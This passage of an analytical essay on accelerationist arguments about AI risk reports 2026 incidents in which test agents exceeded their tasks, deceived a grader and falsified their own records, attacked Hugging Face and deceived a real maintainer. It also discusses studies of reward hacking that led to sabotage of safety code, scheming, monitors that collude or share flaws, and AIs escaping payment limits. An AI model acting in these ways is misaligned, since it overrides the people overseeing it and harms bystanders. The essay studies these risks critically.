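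Some philosophers would reject the thesis outright. They think that there are moral facts, just as there are mathematical ones, and that a mind which fully understood them would act on them. The view that moral facts exist is respectable, but it isn't enough to refute the thesis, since a torturer may know that he is doing wrong. These philosophers can reply that the torturer doesn't really understand this, but then nobody can tell whether a superintelligence understands morality until they see how it behaves.

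Andreessen cites social science for the claim that smarter people do better in almost every domain, including resolving conflicts and understanding others' perspectives. This seems to offer some support for expecting AI to have good goals. But understanding people can also help someone deceive them. The people in such studies also all have human brains, and nearly all grew up wanting friends and fearing disgrace. The studies don't show how intelligence affects a mind without those feelings.

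Even if intelligence did bring better morals, humans might still lose control of a superintelligence. Suppose it correctly concluded that factory farming is a great evil. It might close the farms against the wishes of most voters and refuse to let anyone reopen them. Its values would be better than its overseers', but they could no longer overrule it. An accelerationist who trusts a superintelligence's conscience therefore has a reason not to fear losing control, but can no longer claim that humans will keep it.

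### The clever fool

Andreessen, in turn, accuses pessimists of inconsistency. He says the AI they fear is clever enough to destroy the world but foolish enough to follow a bad instruction to the end. Israetel makes the same point in his debate with Shapira, arguing that a superintelligence that had read every book but still could not get rid of a desire to make paperclips would have less control over its own thinking than a human does.

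The charge succeeds against accounts of AI risk that depend on the machine misunderstanding a request. Some early accounts sound as if this is what happens, as in old tales where a genie grants a wish in a literal and disastrous way. Current language models are good at working out what people mean, and a superintelligence would be better at it, so a catastrophe caused by such a misunderstanding is unlikely.

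But a superintelligent AI can understand the intention behind an instruction without caring about it, as the orthogonality thesis implies. A good tax lawyer, for example, knows what the government was trying to achieve with a rule and uses this knowledge to find the gap in it. We don't consider him unintelligent because he pays less tax than the government intended.

Israetel could reply that a wise AI would examine the aim itself and discard it. People do change their desires, but a smoker who quits does so because he also wants to live longer or save money. An AI with several aims might likewise give up one for the sake of the others. If it wanted only paperclips, it would reject any change to its aim that led to fewer of them. So reflection helps if the AI already has some decent aims to appeal to, and training would have to supply those.

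Shapira answers with a different worry, that an AI with an engine that can do anything is always "one steering wheel turn away" from something its owners really didn't want. On this view, the danger would remain even if the first superintelligence had excellent aims, because someone could copy it and change the copy's aims. When Shapira imagined an AI acquiring a thousand nuclear weapons, Israetel asked how it was supposed to get them. That is a fair question, but it concerns the power an AI would have, so it belongs under O.

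### What AI agents did in July 2026

The best-documented test of these arguments happened by accident. In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a set of software hacking exercises. Each agent had to bring back a piece of data to prove it had broken in. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some of them found a way to communicate and went on to attack Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. The investigators came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

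About 1,200 agents used the message board, and roughly 700 joined the attack. The trouble usually started with agents whose exercise was unsolvable because the flaw they had to exploit turned out to be useless. Within hours, agents had found a way to produce the required data without breaking in. But they believed an automated marker would read their records and disqualify them for cheating, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. Some researched how to falsify their own records, and the investigators found small falsified passages in about 7% of the records they evaluated. The investigators conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marking worked.

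Common Dreams has written that firms are buying the dream of AI workers that never strike, unionise or fight back. These agents did organise themselves, with one assigning work to many others, but they did so to pass a test.

Andreessen's claim fails the earlier test. OpenAI told the agents to solve exercises, and nobody told them to attack another company. Many of the agents that joined the attack wrote that it was outside their task and went ahead anyway, as the tax lawyer would if he were also willing to break the law. Words like "believed" and "wrote" describe the agents' records and behaviour, whether or not the agents felt anything. Singal sees the incident as an example of harm without malice, because the agents were single-minded about finishing a task.

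The agents were also brilliant and foolish at once, a combination that Andreessen's counter-charge assumes is absurd. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents feared, so the answers the agents obtained in the first few hours would have passed. Hundreds of agents joined a sophisticated attack because of a mistake they could have cleared up by asking a member of staff one question.

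The evidence for instrumental convergence is mixed. The agents sought allies, information and influence over the marker without being asked, because these helped them pass. But they didn't put their own survival first. Some took part in experiments that risked their own success for the sake of the group, often after concluding that their own run was already spoiled. Singal quotes a message telling another agent to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath". Andreessen was right that a machine need not share an animal's urge to survive, but the lack of that urge didn't protect Hugging Face.

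These tests don't show that AI agents in general behave like this. If there were at least 20,000 agents in the tests, the ones that used the message board were at most 6% of the total. They had been told to break into things, though the permitted targets were narrower, and many had been given impossible tasks. One agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part.

The incident is also poor evidence of lasting aims. Most activity on the board had died down by 13 July, after many of the agents' runs ended, and the messages were mostly about beating the test. A reader of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* suggests that the agents were just trying very hard to complete the task. The post, written by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last we get. These views are compatible, because a more capable system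 that tried as hard at its task could do much more damage before its run ended.

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, though they say these agents were often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove confidential material, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note. An agent's written reasoning may also not fully explain why it acts. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to find out whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether a developer's planned remedies would address the cause.

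A second set of cases came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which ran cyber security challenges 122 times across seven models. In ten of the runs, about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its misuse safeguards switched off. AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

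Scientific American reports that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get a real software maintainer to accept its code, and he rejected it. AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. Agents also sent people malicious files and left behind accounts that later agents could use.

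AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes in *Incident Report*, dates the events to 25–28 July and says that the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, did no real-world harm. The paper leaves it uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people. If the agent thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, it was mistaken about its surroundings. That is less sinister than deceiving someone it knew to be real, but it is not reassuring in a system with internet access.

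Schneier (2026) calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. The name fits in that the agents pursued a request beyond what anyone wanted. It fits the Hugging Face agents less well, because they knew they were breaking the rules, while a genie in a story often takes a wish too literally.

### Whether training can correct the behaviour

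The difference between models in AISI's runs mildly supports Belrose and Pope's view. If bad behaviour were inherent to AI, we would expect the models to misbehave at more similar rates. Mythos 5 may have behaved worse because of how Anthropic trained it, in which case different training might help. But a more capable model may also find more opportunities to misbehave, and these runs don't separate the two explanations.

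Experiments that change the training are more informative. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to consult written principles against deception before acting. They then tested the models in situations unlike those used in training, looking for "covert actions" such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from the user. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%.

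This is a large improvement, and it carried over to unfamiliar situations, as Belrose and Pope would predict. But the trained models' reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test more often, and the researchers found that this awareness itself made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear without that awareness. The 0.4% figure is also a rate of misbehaviour in artificial tests, not the probability that a superintelligence would have unacceptable aims, so it can't be used as G in the formula.

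In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied where such behaviour comes from. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time.

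Ordinary safety training on conversations then made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. It still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%, seemingly because it no longer learned from cheating that it was the sort of system that breaks rules.

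Optimists can point to how little effort this remedy took, and pessimists to how misleading it would have been to test the models only through conversation. Both results concern models whose misbehaviour people could still recognise and measure. Neither shows that training will fail on a superintelligence, or that it will work on one that is better than its developers at telling a test from real use.

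This makes training the most promising form of the reply, but it depends on developers taking the time to find faults before they build something more capable. According to Singal, OpenAI didn't notice the July attack until Hugging Face told it. Someone then had to work out what the agents had done and why. Fixing the fault would also require retraining the models and checking that it had gone. OpenAI has since paused some of its work for such reasons. An accelerationist who relies on training to keep AI safe needs companies to keep pausing like this, even when a rival is about to release a better model.

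## The reply that markets and rival AIs will keep any system in check

Many supporters of effective accelerationism think AGI would be best aligned if many AGIs competed in the market, since people would keep the ones that served them well and drop the rest. Such choices might lower G a little by rewarding well-behaved systems. The reply mainly concerns F, the chance that attempts to correct a system fail, because competition adds customers, investors and rival AIs to those who could correct it. But competition also discourages pausing, because a company that stops to find a fault may lose customers to one that doesn't. To be enough on its own, competition would have to bring F down to about 0.3%.

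### A "multiplayer game"

Prakash Narayanan defended a version of this reply in November 2026 on Shapira's podcast, Doom Debates. He worked in investment banking and private equity for almost twenty years and now comments on AI on X. He is not the Narayanan who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. He still wants AI to arrive faster, but he removed "e/acc" from his profile within a year of adding it because he disliked the movement's enthusiasm for a post-human future and the fascism he saw attached to it.

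Narayanan thinks recursive self-improvement will arrive within a year, and that AI may already have overtaken every individual human in intelligence. Shapira's introduction says Narayanan puts the probability of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". In the transcript, Narayanan first says it is "probably 0%", with "maybe 5% on the high end". If every figure from 0% to 5% were equally plausible, the average would be 2.5%, which is 25 times the total risk of 0.1% used earlier for an accelerationist. But Narayanan agreed when Shapira said he had completely ruled out all humans dying, so Shapira's summary is reasonably fair.

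We would learn little about loss of control even from a firm zero. Narayanan gives a 5% chance that silicon bodies will have replaced every human body by 2050, and he evidently doesn't count that as doom. He and Shapira also argued about whether humans have any power to lose. Someone who doubts that they do could expect AI to run the world and still answer "zero".

He defends his figure partly by saying that at least four billion people don't believe in doom by 2050. Most of them have probably never tried to estimate the risk, so their lack of worry is weak evidence for his figure. He mainly argues that AI is a "multiplayer game", in which no single system can take control of the future because others are competing with it and somebody has to pay for every data centre.

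The full reply combines four claims: customers will reject AI that harms them, investors will stop funding it, rival AIs will restrain it, and people will notice its failures and correct them.

### Customers who can leave

Customers discipline a company well when they can see that its product is bad and can buy elsewhere. If an AI accountant makes mistakes on a shop's tax return, the owner gets a letter from the tax office, changes supplier and warns other shopkeepers. The developer then has to fix the fault or lose business, even if no regulator has found it.

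Rare faults are harder for a customer to see. Suppose an AI causes serious harm in one job out of every 10,000. A customer who gives it 100 jobs has a 99% chance of seeing no serious harm. A million such customers would see about 10,000 failures, so reviews and news reports could warn people whose experience had been good. This works only if people can still report each failure and switch to a rival AI afterward. Customers would have no chance to learn from a failure that made everyone lose control of AI.

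A capable AI might also hide the harm. A patient can't easily tell whether an AI chose the best treatment for him or the most profitable one for the clinic, and a system trained to please its users might reassure him either way. He could pay a second AI to check the first, but then his safety would depend on the second AI's honesty.

The victims of an AI system are sometimes not its customers, so they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. Hugging Face, for example, had not hired the agents that attacked it. Buyers may even like the abilities that made the attack possible. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira discusses the claim that "the market wants agent swarms".

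### What a company can lose

Governments can protect bystanders by making companies pay for the harm they cause. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) recommends legal liability for AI developers whose systems do damage. A company that has to pay for the accidents it causes has a good reason to prevent them, as long as it can afford the damages.

Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of harm, an expected loss of $500 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion before it goes bankrupt, leaving the remaining victims with nothing. The company's own expected loss is therefore only $10 billion. If it could remove the danger by spending $20 billion, society would gain far more than that, but a company that cared only about its shareholders would refuse.

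One reply is that the law could make the company buy insurance. An insurer that covered $5 trillion of harm and agreed with the 1% estimate would charge at least $50 billion, and much less once the danger was gone. The company would then have a reason to spend $20 billion on removing the danger. However, insurers would need enough money to pay $5 trillion, and they have no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate the 1% from. American law makes the owners of nuclear reactors buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, but it also caps what they owe, so even there others would bear any losses above the cap.

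Concern for its reputation can make a company careful even when no law requires it. If the same company sees a 20% chance that a smaller failure will drive away $100 billion of business, its expected loss rises by $20 billion, to $30 billion. That is enough to justify the $20 billion measure if it prevents both kinds of failure. But a company that cares mainly about its reputation will spend first on faults that customers notice, such as a chatbot that insults them. It has less reason to look for a fault that would stay hidden until it caused a catastrophe.

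Legislators could also require safety measures before a model's release, or let courts impose heavy fines for near misses. Either would work even if the company could never pay for a catastrophe. But these are forms of regulation, which most accelerationists want to avoid. They can consistently say that markets will keep AI safe with the help of strict liability, compulsory insurance and safety law, as long as they don't oppose these measures.

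The calculation leaves out the people who run the company. They would suffer in a catastrophe too, and fear for their own lives may make them more careful than concern for the company's finances would.

### Who pays for the data centres

When Shapira imagined recursive self-improvement transforming the world a million times over, Narayanan answered, "Someone's gotta pay for this." Shapira then raised tiny machines that copy themselves, which Narayanan dismissed as perpetual motion machines. He argued that even an AI that improves itself needs new data centres, which take time to build. That delay is a bottleneck like those discussed earlier, but with his remark about payment he made a separate point, that people with money can refuse to fund a dangerous AI.

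Investors can stop an AI that loses money, but they have less reason to stop a dangerous one that is profitable, especially if it mostly endangers other people. They may not know about the danger, since they usually judge a company by its accounts and what its managers tell them.

The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Narayanan claims as an ally, asks pessimists, "why don't you short the market?" Shorting the market means betting that share prices will fall, and Cowen reasons that clever investors would already be doing this if catastrophe were likely. But the bet would be worthless to investors if the catastrophe killed them before they could collect their winnings.

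Share prices can also rise while investors are worried. Investors who want a return of 5% a year will pay £100 for a share that pays £5 a year for ever. If they come to believe that there is a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe wiping out the share, they will pay only about £83. But if they also expect AI to make the payments grow by 2% a year, the price rises to about £125. A high price therefore doesn't show that investors think AI is safe. Shapira made a similar calculation using his own pessimistic assumptions and still got a share price of twenty times a company's annual profits.

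He concedes more to Cowen on interest rates. People who expect to die or become much richer soon have less reason to save, so interest rates should have to be higher to attract their money. If long-term rates stay low, investors probably don't expect either outcome. But low rates would then be evidence against the explosive growth that accelerationists predict, as well as the catastrophe they dismiss.

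The payment limit would no longer apply if an AI earned its own money. If it can do $3 worth of work for every $2 it spends on renting computers, each hour of computing pays for another hour and a half, and the AI can keep growing until it runs out of customers or computers to rent. Narayanan's comparison to a perpetual motion machine fails here. Such a machine is impossible because it would run without taking in energy, but the AI would take in money from customers, as many ordinary businesses do when they grow by reinvesting their profits.

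*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how people might gradually hand power to AIs. In its example, a company asks an AI to write advertisements from detailed instructions. After a year without problems, the company tells the AI to run the next campaign without such instructions, and eventually gives it a bank account, control over other AIs and authority to hire and fire. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some systems might go further and in effect own themselves.

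An AI could also take what it needs. Shapira and Robert Wright discuss a botnet, a network of hacked computers, that trades with people. An AI running on such a network would not have to persuade anyone to build it a data centre.

Narayanan still has a point about scale, because an AI would find it hard to become rich in secret. Banks ask their customers for identification, large orders of chips attract attention, and the owner of a data centre can cut the power. These obstacles are much weaker against an AI whose earnings make its owners rich, because the people who could shut it down profit from leaving it on.

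### Rival AIs as guards

If several companies build superintelligence, each system might monitor the others. A company would have a commercial reason to look for misconduct, because it could advertise that its AI had caught a rival's AI stealing from customers. The systems would also be fast and clever enough to follow what the others were doing, which human overseers might not be.

Craig Kaplan, an AI designer who owns the web address superintelligence.com, wants to build a network of AIs that he argues could check one another's work faster than humans can think. Shapira explains the plan in *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%*. Kaplan puts the present probability of doom at 10%. He thinks that giving millions of people a personal superintelligence would bring it below 1%, and that networks of them would bring it below 0.01%. So although he is one of the strongest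 believers in AIs that check each other, he does not expect the existing market to provide enough safety, and his low figure depends on someone building his design.

Adding AI guards helps most when they make different mistakes. If five AIs each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous plan, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 100,000. But if there is a 5% chance that they share a flaw that makes them all miss it, the plan gets past them at least 5% of the time, no matter how many guards of the same kind are added. Rival developers train their models on much of the same text, by similar methods, and hire staff from one another, so shared flaws are quite likely. A buyer could choose guards from very different developers, though an unusual system might also be a less capable guard.

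Rivals may also gain more by cooperating than by competing. Two supermarkets compete for shoppers, but both profit if they secretly agree to raise prices. Similarly, two AIs that wanted more computing power might agree to share it instead of reporting each other to humans. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to work separately, but hundreds of them worked together. But they were not commercial rivals, and AIs with different owners and conflicting aims might find it harder to trust each other.

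A balance of power among AIs would not necessarily protect people either. In the late nineteenth century, Britain, France and Germany competed in Africa and each limited what the others could take, but Africans still lost control of the land that was divided. Shapira (2026) goes further in *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, claiming that "even with aligned ASI, the equilibrium is lethal." On this view, people could lose out through the competition itself, even if every system obeyed someone.

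He and Kaplan argued about one way this might happen, in which peaceful "stoner" AIs live beside a "Caesar" AI that wants to conquer the universe. If Caesar gathers computers and energy while the others are content with what they have, it will eventually be strong enough to ignore them. The peaceful AIs could form an alliance against it, as countries do against an aggressor, but they would have to act before it got too far ahead. To keep up, they might also have to gather resources nearly as greedily as Caesar does.

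### Selection for AIs that escape restraint

Hendrycks agrees with effective accelerationists that competition will shape AI, but he draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that natural selection works on anything that varies, passes on its traits, and survives or spreads according to those traits. AIs meet all three conditions. Companies adapt them to different jobs, developers copy the successful ones, and customers abandon the rest.

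He thinks the traits that spread will be bad for us. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI can do nearly everything the first can, and has extra options when breaking the law would be profitable. Using those options only occasionally could be enough for it to do slightly better. Competitors then copy it or lose business. Deceiving overseers and resisting shutdown could spread the same way, without anyone deciding to build an AI with those traits.

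A small advantage is enough for AI agents with weak restraints to become the majority. Suppose they start as 1% of all agents, and companies copy them 10% more often than the others in each generation. They would become the majority after 49 generations, or about four years if companies replaced their agents every month. Hendrycks expects generations to become much shorter than a month once AIs design their own successors.

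By the same calculation, weakly restrained agents almost disappear if they instead spread 10% more slowly than the others. Dog breeders selected for animals that people could live with, and dogs became tamer than wolves. An accelerationist can argue that buyers will select AI systems in a similar way, because no business wants an assistant that lies to it.

Buyers will avoid AIs that cheat them, but they have less reason to avoid AIs that cheat others on their behalf. Suppose an agent can make its owner $1 million by breaking a rule, with a 5% chance of getting caught. The owner profits on average unless the fine is at least $20 million. Whether the market favors AIs that follow the rules therefore depends partly on how well the government detects and fines violations, yet accelerationists would like to keep the government out of the market.

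Hendrycks also tells a hopeful story, which he considers highly improbable. A trustworthy company called OpenMind discovers how to build human-level AI and sells it so cheaply that nobody bothers to build a rival. Its researchers' good intentions then shape nearly every AI in the world, so safety in this story comes from a monopoly. An accelerationist can fairly reply that if OpenMind's researchers proved less trustworthy, there would be no competitor to turn to.

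Hendrycks proposes designing AIs' motives carefully, limiting what they may do, and creating institutions that reward them for cooperating, so that the outcome isn't left to luck or to a monopoly. If these measures worked, competition might be fairly safe.

### Learning from failures

Zack Korman, a security engineer, bases his argument more on people's ability to recover from mistakes. He worried about AI doom in 2016 while studying at Oxford, but no longer does. In an October 2026 debate with Shapira, he said that "bad things can happen without it being extinction", and that people would then have a chance to step in. He expects security failures to create many such chances before anything irreversible happens.

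Shapira objected that Korman was imagining somebody with a big red button for stopping AI, when no such person exists. Korman replied that someone at another company might warn OpenAI, and that if OpenAI found it could no longer stop its own system, Donald Trump could order a drone strike on it. People do have options beyond the developer's own controls, but a strike works only if the government knows where the system is running and the system has no copies elsewhere.

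Korman runs Embroidery, a company that uses AI to monitor AI agents, so he profits if people think monitoring is worthwhile. His work also gives him more practical experience of failures than most people in this debate. He doesn't trust every safeguard, and has published three reasons why isolating an AI agent won't make it secure.

People must notice a failure before they can correct it, and the record from 2026 is discouraging. Adam Gleave, an AI safety researcher, reviewed that year's incidents for The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026), a programme that Narayanan co-hosts. He found "precisely zero cases" in which the researchers running an evaluation noticed the problem first. OpenAI discovered one break-in on its own network because agents overloaded an internal software store that they were using as a message board. It discovered the attack on Hugging Face on 19 July, eleven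 days after the attack began and three days after Hugging Face announced it.

Narayanan pressed Gleave on the base rate, the share of runs in which an agent misbehaves. This matters because a few alarming cases among millions of runs might be weak evidence about the typical agent. But a low base rate also makes monitoring harder. Suppose one run in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 99% of the dangerous runs and 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 runs it will catch 99 dangerous ones and raise 999 false alarms, so about nine alarms in ten will be false.

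The logs that would have revealed the incidents already existed, so Gleave proposes that companies build a system that alerts staff at once. The system might raise too many false alarms to stop agents automatically, but people could investigate the alerts. This supports Korman's view that failures teach useful lessons, provided that companies act on them.

People must then be able to undo the damage, or at least stop it spreading. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the omicron variant of covid-19 infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of scientists detecting and sequencing it. People noticed omicron almost immediately and still could not contain it. An AI that copied itself across the internet might be similarly hard to contain, though engineers can repair computers faster than doctors can vaccinate a population.

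Korman also appeals to history, which he says is full of disasters that could have happened and never did. This record is less reassuring than it sounds, because if a disaster had killed everyone, nobody would be here to discuss it. Some escapes also depended on luck. Hendrycks and colleagues write that during the Cuban Missile Crisis, the captain and political officer of a Soviet submarine agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. On any other submarine in those waters, they say, the two officers' agreement would have been enough to launch it. Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it.

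Suppose there are ten serious AI failures, each with a 2% chance of being irreversible. The chance that at least one is irreversible is about 18%. If people learn enough from each failure to halve the next one's chance of being irreversible, the total falls to about 4%. Korman is right that learning makes a large difference, but 4% is still more than ten times the value of F that this reply requires, and the calculation assumes that AI doesn't become more dangerous while people are learning.

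Korman asks Shapira why people would have to follow the curve "down to the very bottom" once AI begins to make life worse. The question is fair, since most bad trends do not end in ruin. One answer is that people might not recognise the trend as bad until they could no longer reverse it.

### Markets that work while people lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues call this possibility gradual disempowerment. In their account, people lose influence because companies, governments and cultural institutions need them less and less, and this can happen even if no AI plots against anyone and no single failure is large enough to cause alarm.

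They first explain why the economy serves people at all. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and workers have received about 60% of its output for over a century. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of strangers earn a living by growing, shipping and brewing it, and he can pay for it because other people want his work too. If AI does the work instead, companies no longer have to pay him, so he has less to spend and less influence over what they produce.

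Competition drives this process. Kulveit and colleagues, like Mowshowitz, expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose out to those that don't. They also predict that people will stop training for jobs they think AI will take, so employers will find fewer skilled humans and will turn to AI even sooner.

They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable while their share of the economy shrinks. For example, if human incomes double while the economy grows a hundredfold, their share of income falls from 100% to 2%. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

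The political effects could be worse than the economic ones. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. If its revenue came from AI companies instead, it would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Voters could demand protection, but the companies would have money to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each system with its developer's intentions would not be enough to prevent this, because it could happen even while each AI followed its owner's instructions.

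The formula used earlier leaves this route out, so an accelerationist who gives G a tiny value would still have to address it. Narayanan probably knew the argument before he debated Shapira, because David Duvenaud, one of its authors, appeared on his programme in June 2026 (The Cognitive Revolution, *AI:AM #4*).

Economists may object that people will always have something to sell, because of comparative advantage. David Ricardo showed in the nineteenth century that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. The idea also came up in Israetel's debate with Shapira, as a possible reason for AI to keep humans around. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or cook 10 meals in an hour, while a person can write one report or cook one meal. The AI could write ten reports in the time it takes to cook a meal, while the person could write only one. Both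 gain if the person cooks and the AI writes.

Ricardo's argument shows that people could still find work, but not that they could live on their wages. Suppose anyone can run another copy of the AI for £1 an hour. It cooks ten meals in that time, so a meal costs 10p to make, and nobody will pay the person, who cooks one meal an hour, more than 10p an hour. If he needs £2 an hour for food and rent, he can't survive on the most useful work available to him. Comparative advantage protects him better if computing power stays scarce, because running the AI for an hour then costs much more. He is also better off if customers prefer a human for some jobs, such as looking after children.

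Property rights are a better defence, because people who own shares in AI companies don't need wages. If the economy grows a hundredfold, even a small shareholding could support a family. Governments could tax some of the profits and pay an income to everybody else. AI companies would also have a reason to respect human property, since a court that let someone seize a pensioner's shares might let someone seize the companies' property too.

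This could keep people alive and comfortable, but it is less certain to keep them in control. A child who inherits a bank owns it, but the managers run it and she can't judge their decisions. Shareholders in a company run by superintelligent AI might be in a similar position for life. They could vote to replace one AI with another, but they would probably need an AI to tell them which was better. Property rights also depend on governments to enforce them, and Kulveit and colleagues note that governments have seized property before.

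*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will progress without interruption while humans lose influence. Capability sceptics can reject that assumption, but an accelerationist who expects superintelligence within a few years already accepts most of it.

Gradual disempowerment is far from certain. It would unfold over years, which would give people time to change tax laws, protect some jobs or ban AI from holding office. The paper "Gradual Disempowerment" says that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. But that is partly because it hasn't happened yet, and governments rarely make detailed plans for distant problems.

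### Why the developers paused in 2026

Several leading developers voluntarily slowed down in 2026, which is evidence against the claim that companies that resist competitive pressure always lose out. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it stopped more work in September. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Anthropic's delay followed in November.

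Competition explains some of this behaviour. A business that gives an AI access to its accounts wants the AI to stay within its authority, so GPT-6.1 Astra may simply have been a bad product. By holding it back, OpenAI avoided angry customers and possible lawsuits. If that was the main reason, the market kept the model in check before any customer used it. But holding it back also gave rivals time to win business with their own models, and competition normally pushes a company to release early and fix faults later.

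The training pauses are harder to explain this way, because customers can't see what happens in training and so don't directly reward a company for stopping it. Embarrassment over the Hugging Face attack may have played a part, and so may fear of having to pay for another one.

Regulation did not directly cause the September pause. No law ordered OpenAI to stop, and Trump and the six companies signed their voluntary accord only afterward. But companies also respond to the threat of regulation. Shapira and Wright discuss an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If so, OpenAI may have paused partly to show the agency that it was behaving responsibly.

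The developers say they were worried, and the timing supports them. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its own systems had done things it didn't want. Its president, Greg Brockman, also withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to a political fund backed by the AI industry. He may have had a change of heart, or he may have been protecting his reputation while politicians were investigating his company. Fear, concern for reputation and the threat of regulation were all reasons to act this way, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

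The pauses are good evidence that a leading developer will accept some loss to correct a fault, and an accelerationist can use them to argue for a lower F. But if fear was an important cause of the pauses, the safety they provided came from developers who rejected his view that the danger is close to zero. Had he persuaded them, they would have had less reason to pause.

The delays announced in August and November were also short enough for a company to make up the lost time. Nobody yet knows whether a company would stop for two years while a rival took its customers, investors and best researchers.

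## The reply that humans will merge with AI

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused work in 2026, people were restraining AI from the outside. An accelerationist who doubts that anyone can restrain a superintelligence this way can reply instead that people will become part of it, so there will be no separate AI to escape their control.

This reply mainly concerns F, because people who could think as well as a superintelligence might be able to correct it. Suppose that a completed merger would remove the danger entirely and that F would otherwise be 0.5, the sceptic's figure. To bring F down to 0.0028, the accelerationist would have to be about 99.4% sure that the merger would happen in time.

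### Implants, uploads and phones

*The Merge*, Ashlee Vance's LIFE magazine profile of the first person with a Neuralink brain implant, describes the Merge as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. People use the word for several things. One is a brain-computer interface, which reads signals from the brain through electrodes and uses software to turn them into commands for a machine. Another is uploading, which would copy a person's mind into a computer, where it would run as a program. Some people use the word more loosely, claiming that anyone who relies on phones and chatbots has already merged with AI.

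The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea of merging with AI in books such as *The Singularity Is Near*. He expects this to "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by 2045, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a sceptical book chapter about him. He sees merging as the next step after pacemakers and artificial limbs. He has also called a person a "mind file", a program with no backup. If he is right about that, uploading a person could save their life and not merely create an imitation of them.

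In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman presented merger as a way to avoid conflict. He reasoned that if humans and superhuman AI both want to be the dominant species, they will fight, so they would do better to become one team. He called this "probably our best-case scenario". Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink in 2016, had a similar motive. Stanford University's *Brain implants could be the next computer mouse* quotes the mission statement he gave the company in 2020: "If you can't beat em, join em."

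Both men acknowledged the danger. Musk's slogan implies that people might not beat a superintelligence, and Altman's argument depends on AI having goals and being willing to fight for them. An accelerationist who says that AI has no more goals than a toaster can therefore use Altman's argument only as a fallback, in case AI does have goals. Hudson (2017), replying to Altman, pointed out that the argument also assumes the machines will want to bring us with them.

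Altman thought the merger had already started, because phones direct what we do and social media feeds determine how we feel. He suggested that it might end with everyone becoming close friends with a chatbot. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that people who have intimate relationships with AI haven't merged with it. A husband and wife may depend on each other for everything and still disagree about where to live. Altman's examples also weaken the case for accelerationism. He admitted that he found it very hard to resist the algorithms, so if a merger has begun, a loss of control seems to have begun with it.

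### Whether implants will be ready in time

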